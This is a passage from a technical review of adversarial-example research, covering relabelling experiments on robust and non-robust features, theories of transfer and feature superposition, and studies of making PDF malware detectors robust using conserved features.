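Random targets have another weakness, because a new network can also learn robust features from the changes, and some of its accuracy may then have nothing to do with non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker who can move it by at most 0.1 cannot change its sign. Suppose the label is also +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the labels are random, the average of label times feature starts at zero, but the search in step 3 moves the feature by up to 0.1 towards the label, which can raise the average to 0.1. If the labels are instead always the opposite of the true class, the average starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would predict the wrong class.

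*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, each provably able to withstand changes of up to 0.25, and trained a new linear classifier on only those features of the relabelled photographs. It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets. The second score is worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features were misleading.

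Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the random-target score on restricted ImageNet. The corresponding CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%, so leakage could account for more than a third of it, or about a quarter if both scores are first reduced by the 10% that guessing would achieve. Goh describes the estimate as a weak lower bound because more complex robust features may also leak. The estimate could also be too high, because the changes in the relabelled photographs could be as large as 0.5, twice the size for which Goh had proved the features robust. Some of these features may therefore not be robust to the changes actually used.

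Goh concluded that the random-target results should be treated with caution but that the fixed-target results are more reliable. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage was a valid concern and said it was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-target version, but that it did not affect their main claim.

### Could the new network simply be copying the old one?

The second network might score well even if the changes had no useful features. The first network classifies ordinary photographs very well, and the relabelled photographs may contain enough information about its decisions for the second network to reproduce those decisions. Eric Wallace raised a version of this objection in the same published discussion, with experiments in which networks learned from other kinds of wrongly labelled data.

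Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network cannot be copying the first one's internal weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. They had already proposed that the second network can copy the features the first one uses, and this leads to good accuracy only if those features are useful. They gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

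This leaves the possibility that enough examples of a network's decisions would reveal its whole decision rule. That can happen with a linear classifier, given about as many examples as there are values in each input. Deep networks are far more complex, and Engstrom and colleagues cite a failed attempt to reconstruct one from its predictions on random inputs. More directly, another contributor to the discussion made adversarial examples whose labels also matched the first network's answers, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

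### The replication on biomedical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-target experiment in April 2026 on five collections of small medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and microscope images of tissue. The researchers altered only images that the first network had classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common classes do not dominate.

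Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five collections. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue images, where chance is 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays, where chance is 50%). Doubling the permitted change to 8/255 raised some scores and lowered others, but all stayed well above chance.

The replication did not include a fixed-target version or a test for leakage, so some of this accuracy may come from robust features. PneumoniaMNIST may be an exception because it has only two classes. If every target had to differ from the original class, the targets were in effect fixed, and any robust features would have led to wrong predictions.

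The non-robust features added useful information beyond the robust ones. On PathMNIST, an ordinary network reached 88.55% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, reached 76.08%. Across the five collections, adversarial training reduced accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

The ordinary networks lost this advantage when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast. The ordinary PathMNIST network fell to 24.89%, compared with 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. On the OctMNIST collection, the ordinary network scored 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. Most of the networks trained on relabelled images dropped to slightly above chance, although the one for PneumoniaMNIST still did well. The patterns in the changes therefore generalised to new images of the same kind but mostly not to degraded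 ones. The ordinary networks might have trailed the adversarially trained ones by less if the researchers had trained them on blurred or noisy images. The researchers also tested only one type of network, on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### What a change contains, according to theory

These experiments don't explain how a change too faint to notice can hold enough information for a classifier to learn a class. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) explains this mathematically for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1. It assumes that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two have almost no overlap. The overlap of two images x and z, written x · z, is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values.

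Under these assumptions, earlier mathematical work shows that the trained network classifies a new image z by the sign of

D(z) = Σ λ_k y_k (x_k · z)

The sum runs over all the training images x_k with their classes y_k, and each λ_k is a positive weight. In other words, the network compares z with every training image and lets each one vote for its own class. The most effective small change to an image therefore points in the direction

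s = Σ λ_k y_k x_k

or in the opposite direction if the target class is −1. Although it looks like noise, the change is a faint blend of the entire training set, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted.

Now suppose a second network learns from N altered images with random targets t_n, each equal to +1 or −1. Each altered image is x_n + ε t_n s/‖s‖, and its label is t_n. If every image has the same weight, the second network classifies z by the sign of

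(1/N) Σ t_n (x_n · z) + ε (s · z)/‖s‖

The first term comes from the visible contents of the images. Its signs are random, so the contributions largely cancel. The second term comes from the changes. The target appears in both the change and the label, and since t_n² = 1, every image contributes in the same direction. Because s · z equals D(z), the second term is the first network's rule multiplied by a positive number. For a test image that overlaps slightly with all the training images, the first term shrinks relative to the second as 1/√N, so with enough training images the two networks agree. They may disagree on a test image that closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest.

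The proof applies only to very small changes. Ignoring constants, the largest change it allows is √N times smaller than usual, where N is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is a factor of more than 200. The main result also covers only random targets, and the case of always-opposite targets needs a further assumption about which features ordinary networks prefer. Kumano and colleagues did not ask whether the features in the changes are robust, so their theory explains why networks can learn from the changes but not how much of that learning comes from leakage.

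Their experiments with larger networks included MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which have ten classes each, like CIFAR-10. They limited either the overall size of the change, as Ilyas and colleagues had, or the number of pixels changed.

| Dataset | Overall size limited, random targets | Overall size limited, fixed targets | Few pixels changed, random targets | Few pixels changed, fixed targets |
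|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 0.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 16.8% |

When the overall size of the changes was limited, the fixed-target networks did better than guessing on all three datasets. When only a few pixels were changed, the fixed-target networks for digits and clothing scored close to zero, which suggests that they learned the visible shapes rather than the faint patterns. Whether a network learns the faint patterns therefore depends on both the dataset and the kind of change.

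Kumano and colleagues also added adversarial changes to images of random noise. This rules out another kind of leakage, in which a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" happens to have a horse in the background. Networks trained only on these images classified 28% to 33% of real digits and 26% to 30% of real clothing images correctly. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than guessing.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), by the same researchers, drops the assumption that images are nearly orthogonal. Its proof works for any data and any size of change, and uses a standard method of making the changes, but it requires a hidden layer so wide that training barely alters each individual weight. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, and that square is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 photograph. In experiments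 on artificial data, however, about 100 hidden units were enough.

This proof guarantees that the two networks agree on an image if the image is far enough from the boundary between the classes and simplified versions of the two networks agree on it. The second condition assumes part of what we want to explain, though it is easier to check on simple formulas than on trained networks.

If each adversarial change is a blend of training images, it may have more in common with ordinary image features than it appears to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that a network's non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as its more robust ones. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further and argues that the changes contain features people can recognise, which would explain why networks can learn from seemingly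 wrong labels. Both papers make the distinction between robust and non-robust features less sharp. They are still compatible with the fixed-target results, because a faint trace of a frog's markings can be easy to erase even if a person would recognise a stronger version of it.

### Why one change fools several networks

A change made to fool one network often fools others too, even if they have a different architecture and were trained on different photographs. This property, called transfer, would be puzzling if the networks' weaknesses were unrelated. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same useful features, including the non-robust ones, so a change that alters those features can mislead all of them. This would also explain an earlier finding that different networks are vulnerable to many of the same directions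 of change.

To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target photographs made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. An architecture that learns well from these photographs presumably tends to use the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so changes made for the ResNet-50 should more easily fool ordinary networks with that architecture. As predicted, the changes more often fooled ordinary networks whose architectures had reached higher test accuracy after training on the fixed-target photographs. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if the attacked network chose the intended target class.

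The result is a correlation across only five architectures. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 in some other way might both learn well from the ResNet-50's adversarial examples and be easily fooled by them. A new network learned nothing from adversarial examples that were designed not to transfer, which provides some further support.

### Do the features help only networks trained on labels?

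The networks described so far all learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. They compared supervised training with three methods that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give altered copies of the same image similar representations. In masked image modelling it fills in hidden parts of an image, and in a diffusion model it removes added noise. After each kind of training, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation and measured the classifier's accuracy.

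They made new images rather than using the relabelled photographs described above. They slightly changed randomly chosen photographs until an ordinary network represented each one much like a second photograph, then gave it the second photograph's label. They made a comparison set of robust features in a similar way, but used an adversarially trained network and did not limit the size of the change. For each training method, they divided the accuracy achieved with each set by the accuracy achieved with ordinary photographs.

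On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. The corresponding ratios for robust features were 0.880 and 0.861. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

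This comparison puts the non-robust features at a disadvantage. The visible content of those images came from a random photograph and was unrelated to the label. Nothing in training without labels pushes a network to represent a faint pattern instead of the visible content, however well the pattern predicts the class.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. They started from random noise, so no visible content competed with the pattern, and made the changes with networks trained by each of the three label-free methods. When a contrastive network was used to make the changes, another contrastive network that learned from them reached 60.02% accuracy, but supervised training reached only 18.71%. For diffusion models the figures were 31.08% and 14.07%. Supervised training learned little from these patterns even though it had the labels. This is better evidence that much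 of what the changes contain depends on the training method.

Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well among three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. In one test on CIFAR-10, changes designed to disrupt contrastive learning reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classification reduced it to 0.78%. But when they replaced the contrastive objective with a simpler one, which moved the altered image's representation away from the original's, accuracy dropped to 33.20%. They accept that the separation between training methods is not absolute.

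The two groups disagree partly about what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the class, and the fixed-target experiment is good evidence that some non-robust features do. Li and colleagues also require a feature to work across training methods. Their results do not invalidate the relabelling experiment, but they limit the explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are vulnerable to the same changes only if they also learned from the data in a similar way.

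## Do all adversarial examples exploit useful features?

The relabelling experiments showed that some adversarial changes contain features that help to classify new images, but not that all of them do. Others may exploit a flaw in a particular network, which better training could fix without any loss of accuracy, whereas removing a useful feature also removes information. Others may work through interference, in which a network that represents more features than it has dimensions detects one feature incorrectly when an attacker changes others. In that case, the data may contain no feature to remove.

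*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how relying less on non-robust features affects accuracy. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. The adversarially trained network was therefore about six percentage points less accurate overall, but it avoided some of the ordinary network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute those mistakes to non-robust features that pointed to the wrong class. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since two ordinary networks with different random starting weights also disagree on some images.

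### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features of the target class. The usual search repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most lowers the network's loss for the target class, which may add real features of that class. For example, if the target is "plane", the search may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

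To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The new search looked for the altered image x′ with the lowest value of

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(f_i, x′, y) over the ten other networks

Here f is the network under attack, f_i is one of the others, t is the target class and y is the true class. The first term is low when f predicts t, and the second is low when the other networks still predict y. If those networks also associate blue with planes, making the dog bluer raises the second term. The search therefore favours changes that affect only f.

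Nakkiran then tested the changes on a newly trained network outside the ten and used them to repeat the fixed-target experiment. The changes were limited either to 8/255 per pixel value or to an overall size of 2.5.

| Search and limit | Fools f | Also fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the changes | Match with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
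| Nakkiran's, per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, overall size | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, overall size | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f, the network they were designed to fool, almost every time, but they rarely fooled another network. A new network trained on the perturbed images, labeled with their target classes, learned to associate the visible shapes with those labels. For example, it was trained on perturbed dogs labeled "frog", so it classified unaltered dogs as frogs.

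The 2.5% accuracy does not by itself prove that the changes lacked features of the target class, because the second term also favours changes that strengthen features of the true class, which would push a new network towards the shifted labels. Random targets avoid this problem because features of the true class do not predict a random label. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, the new network scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for the usual search. The changes therefore contained almost nothing that helped a new network recognise the target classes.

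Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the cause of the flaw is clear. Every image is either all black (−1 for each pixel value) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can distinguish the two classes even if an attacker shifts every value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until its predictions matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

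To match a wrong label, the network has to classify one white image differently from other white images that differ only in noise, so its output must change sharply over very small distances. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the images, the network was robust. Stopping early should not reduce accuracy, because memorising wrong labels does not help the network classify new images.

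Nakkiran argues that this dataset has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based only on the data. It does have them under the definition Ilyas and colleagues use, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that has the same value on all the data and differs only on altered inputs. Nakkiran therefore considers that definition vacuous.

Engstrom and colleagues, who ran the original relabelling experiment, agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which is enough to show that fixing a network's flaws will not make it robust. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer.

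They further argued that the usual search must do more than leak a few traces of the target class, because their new network had learned the faint patterns rather than the visible shapes. That result depends on the set-up. When Nakkiran used the usual search and limited the change to each pixel value, the new network's answers matched the visible shapes 40.4% of the time and the true classes 23.7% of the time.

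### How often does an ordinary attack find a flaw?

Nakkiran designed his search to find flaws, whereas Crawford and colleagues measured how often the usual search finds them. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' probabilities for each class. They then measured how far this average moved when they replaced the original image with the altered one, and divided the result by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes.

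A score near 1 means the copies responded as if the image had really changed class. A score near 0 means the change affected only the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call such an example an "adversarial bug". The table gives their results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are shares of the successful attacks only.

| Training | Limit per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
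|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Many of the successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited flaws at the smallest limit, but almost none did at 8/255. Similarly, on photographs of house numbers, the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

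These shares describe only the changes that the usual search finds, and other changes could also fool the network. At the same limit of 8/255, Nakkiran's search fooled a similar network 98.6% of the time with changes that hardly ever transferred to other networks. Most images therefore seem to be vulnerable to both kinds of change, so a defence against only one kind leaves the network open to the other.

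Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to find weights whose loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. It made flaws much rarer at small perturbation limits, and Crawford and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved robustness to small changes without reducing standard accuracy. But it did not make the useful features more robust. The smallest change that altered them averaged 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) after adversarial training. So some flaws can be fixed easily, as the first explanation predicts, but the network remains easy to attack through its useful features.

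Crawford and colleagues tested the distinction by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to the altered images. Images from the usual search kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to their original class. Despite this difference, Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of change probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

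The score assumes that all copies of a network learn the same useful features. It would mislabel a useful feature as a flaw if only the attacked network had learned it, and a flaw as a useful feature if all five networks shared it.

### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. If the layer represents more features than it has numbers, which is called superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three features in two dimensions. The directions are 120 degrees apart:

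w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For feature 1, the total before this last step is

f₁ − 0.5 f₂ − 0.5 f₃

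| Feature values | Stored numbers | Values read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network correctly recovers the values of all three features when only one is present, but when all three are fully present, their directions cancel out and the result looks the same as an empty input.

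This arrangement works well if features rarely occur together. If each feature appears in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of inputs. But an attacker can create inputs that combine them.

Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by checking whether its reading of feature 1 is above 0.7. Feature 1 is always 1 in one class and 0 in the other, and the attacker can't change it. Features 2 and 3 are unrelated to the class. The attacker raises each of them to 0.4, which lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.6, and the classifier gets the input wrong.

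The only useful feature here is perfectly robust, so there is no useful non-robust feature to delete. Deleting features 2 and 3 would stop the attack, but the network may need them for other decisions. Adding a third dimension would also stop it, without deleting any features.

### Experiments with too few dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the vulnerability of small networks to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other theories can explain adversarial examples without it.

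Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct the features. They increased superposition indirectly by making each feature rarer, from always present to present 10% of the time. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average input size to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

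With an attack designed from the known arrangement of the features, the network's vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99. With a more standard attack, vulnerability also rose overall, but it dropped sharply when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Their arrangement therefore matters as well as their number. Making features rarer also changed the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have made the networks look less vulnerable, because fewer units would be active.

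They could not vary superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier, so they studied a ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the last group of layers, unaltered images activated 126 of these features on average, adversarial images from a multi-step attack activated 351, and those from a simpler one-step attack activated 128.

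We would expect the jump to 351 if the attack worked by slightly disturbing many features, but it could also happen if the attack inserted useful features of another class or if the autoencoder represented unusual inputs poorly. Gorton and Lewis also found signs that adversarial training reduces superposition, although Shi and colleagues cite a study that used another measure and found that the number of features sometimes rose instead.

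*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses a small classification task. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m numbers and uses them to score the classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true class, which can be recalculated exactly.

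They proved that the change of a given size that most favours a target class t over the original class s points in the direction

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

W_e is the table of weights that compresses the input, W_eᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to score classes s and t. The attack can therefore also change the evidence for a third class, if that class's direction overlaps with the difference between w_s and w_t. A standard attack found changes that pointed in almost exactly the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions had a similarity of about zero.

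When the network had as many numbers as classes, the classes' directions were at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two numbers, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five numbers, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Robust accuracy was below 100% even without superposition, possibly because the networks also made ordinary mistakes. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

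The share of attacks that transferred between networks with different random starting weights varied with the correlations in the training data. When the pieces of evidence in the data were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When pieces of evidence for two classes tended to occur together in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred.

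Full-sized classifiers can also have too few dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. To study the effect on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the overlap between the class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

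The wider final layer removed most of the interference there but did not make the networks much more robust. With changes of up to 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two numbers in the layer and 13.8% with ten, while standard accuracy was 57.6% and 89.1%. The narrow networks kept about 20% of their standard accuracy under attack, and the wide ones about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with standard accuracy, so adversarial vulnerability is not simply a sign of a weaker network. The remaining vulnerability could come from useful features, from flaws or from interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

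### Which explanation fits which observation?

| Observation | Flaws in one network | Useful features | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes fool a classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, shown in small networks |
| The same change fools other networks | Rarely | Yes, if they learned the same features | Yes, if they arrange features alike |
| A new network learns from relabelled images | No | Yes | Possibly, but untested |

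A classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without superposition. The Android malware detector Drebin gives each feature its own weight, so features don't interfere with each other, but adding benign features to malware still caused Drebin to misclassify it.

Interference and useful features may both contribute to transfer. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, correlations in the training data determined how the networks arranged their features, so transfer caused by interference would also stem from the data. The training method may affect this arrangement too, which could help explain why Li and colleagues found little transfer between networks trained by different methods on the same images.

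Networks that use the same features but arrange them differently would help compare the two explanations. Stevinson and colleagues may have come close to producing such networks when they fine-tuned a network already trained on millions of other images. The fine-tuned versions classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but their final layer arranged the classes differently after each random start. If interference in that layer is the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer less well between these versions.

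The relabelling results are harder to explain by interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test whether a new network could learn from such combinations. In the small classification task, the most effective change raises the evidence for the target class and alters the evidence for other classes. A new network could learn from the added evidence for the target class, which is a useful feature in the ordinary sense. The changes in evidence for other classes would help it only if they also tended to accompany the target class in real images.

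The same attack can therefore involve both interference and useful features. Whether a feature is useful depends on the data, but how easily an attacker can disrupt a network's detection of it also depends on how the network represents it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. Similarly, Li and colleagues used other methods to train networks on images designed to contain only robust features, and found that the resulting networks were hardly robust.

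The score used by Crawford and colleagues cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Copies of a network that arrange their features alike will respond to the same interference, so an attack that exploits that interference would score as if it had used a useful feature. Their finding that few attacks at 8/255 exploit flaws therefore does not show that the rest depend on features that could be removed from the data. A list of fragile features from one network may also be wrong for another, even one trained on the same images.

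## What happens when manipulable features are deleted from a malware detector?

Engineers choose the features of many malware detectors in advance, so they can delete one by removing it from the list. Xu and colleagues recommended deleting manipulable features after evading two PDF detectors, although they suspected that few robust features, if any, would remain. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared detectors built only from features that malware needs in order to work with detectors that kept every feature.

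They used the same automated search as Xu and colleagues, which checks in an isolated test system that each altered file is still malicious. They attacked two detectors that record structural paths and two versions of PDFRate. The detector with 6,087 paths, which Xu and colleagues called Hidost, is here called SL2013. The name Hidost instead refers to a later version that merges similar paths into 961 features. One version of PDFRate uses the values of its 135 features, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

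Their measure, evasion robustness, is the share of 100 malicious files for which the search found no variant that got past the detector. SL2013 scored 16% and Hidost 2%. Xu and colleagues had evaded the 6,087-path detector with every file, but Tong and colleagues found that a bug had made the attack software test the wrong feature values.

### Finding the conserved features

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function, and they apply the term only to features that are either present or absent. They looked for conserved structural paths in three steps:

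1. Delete each object in a malicious file in turn and run the result in the test system. If the file still behaves maliciously, the object's path is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a benign file and test again. A path stays on the list only if both deletion and replacement stop the malicious behaviour.
3. Combine the lists from many files. Drop a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if it was non-conserved in at least three times as many files as it was conserved.

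In their tests, Tong and colleagues identified only eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, seven among Hidost's 961, and four among the 135 in the version of PDFRate that records whether each feature is present or absent. Four of SL2013's eight conserved features concern JavaScript. The others include the path to an action that runs when someone opens the file, and the path to the document's pages.

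The procedure shows which parts these particular files need, but other malware may not need them. In the test data, 14% of the malicious files used no JavaScript.

### A detector with eight features

When Tong and colleagues trained SL2013 on its eight conserved features alone, the search failed for all 100 files. This result depends heavily on how they chose the features. They kept only those whose deletion or replacement stops the malware from working, and the search works by deleting, inserting and swapping objects.

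The smaller detector did much worse on ordinary files. At a false alarm rate of 4%, it missed 11% of malware, or about 580 missed files and 180 false alarms on a test set of 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign files. Given one random malicious file and one random benign file, the full SL2013 gave the malicious one the higher score more than 99.9% of the time. A detector that checked only for JavaScript also withstood the search and missed 14% of malware at the same false alarm rate, so the other conserved features added little.

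Detectors that used only conserved features also failed against attacks that hid those features from them. Tong and colleagues exploited a flaw in the program that computes PDFRate's features to make it miss keywords that were still in the file. The version of PDFRate with only the four conserved features had zero robustness to this attack. Another attack placed the malicious script at paths that SL2013 and Hidost did not record, and a substantial share of files evaded their conserved-only versions. The malware still contained the parts it needed, but the detectors did not measure them and had few other features to rely on.

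### Why correlation cannot identify them

Statistical feature selection is much easier than running thousands of altered files. Tong and colleagues tried it by training a linear version of SL2013 with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes those of less helpful features to zero. They adjusted the penalty until eight features remained. Only three of the eight were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade.

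The same method picked three of Hidost's seven conserved features and one of PDFRate's four. Relaxing the penalty until the method picked every conserved feature increased the selection to 510 features for SL2013, 154 for Hidost and 83 for PDFRate. These selections also included hundreds of features that an attacker might be able to change.

Suppose that in a training set, every file without an author name runs a script when someone opens it, and no file with an author name does. The features "has no author name" and "runs a script when opened" then have identical values in every file, so any method that uses only those values and the class labels has to rate them equally. But an attacker can easily add an author name, while removing the script may disable the malware. Ordinary training data don't show this difference, so someone has to change each feature and see whether the malware still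 works.

Choosing features by correlation can also favour the wrong ones. Missing metadata is a good predictor that a PDF is malicious, but malware authors can easily add metadata. The path to a document's pages is conserved, but it does little to distinguish malicious PDFs from benign ones, which also have pages. A conserved feature may therefore not be robust, because it may not be useful for classification.

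### Keeping every feature and retraining

Tong and colleagues' alternative was to keep all the features and retrain the detector against simulated attacks. For each malicious training file, the simulated attacker looks for the list of features x with the lowest value of

f(x) + λ · c(x, x_M)

f is the detector's malice score, and x_M is the file's original list of features. For present-or-absent features, c is the number of features that differ between the two lists. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much each change adds to the total. Most of the experiments use λ = 0.005, so changing 100 features adds only 0.5.

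Tong and colleagues added the resulting lists to the training data as malicious examples, retrained the detector and repeated the process. Their new version adds one rule, that the simulated attacker must not change any conserved feature. Without this rule, the attacker can erase features the malware needs to work, and the detector then trains on lists that no working malware could have.

The table gives evasion robustness against the automated search.

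| Detector | Original | Retrained on the search itself | Retrained on simulated attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, values | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
| PDFRate, present or absent | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Fixing the conserved features made the simulated attacks much more useful for SL2013 and Hidost. It also preserved their performance on ordinary files, where SL2013 ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one more than 99.9% of the time and Hidost about 99.8% of the time.

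Retraining detectors on the search itself made them similarly robust to that search, but often not to other attacks. Most of these detectors had zero robustness to an attack that only adds features, while the detectors retrained with conserved features fixed still caught every file.

Retraining PDFRate with all its features also protected it against the attack that reduced the conserved-only version's robustness to zero. Robustness was 98% when the conserved features were held fixed during retraining and 100% when they were not. In this case, the benefit came from retraining with the full set of features, and knowing which ones were conserved added nothing.

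The choice of which features to fix also affected the two detectors differently. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the conserved features related to JavaScript, SL2013's robustness rose from 87% to 100%, but Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. They did not determine how much small errors in the list of conserved features matter.

A defender can also discard information without deleting a feature. Reducing PDFRate's feature values to present or absent raised its robustness against the search from 2% to 100% with no retraining. A strengthened attack that imitates benign files was somewhat more successful against this version, while the retrained versions remained robust.

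### Stripping Windows programs

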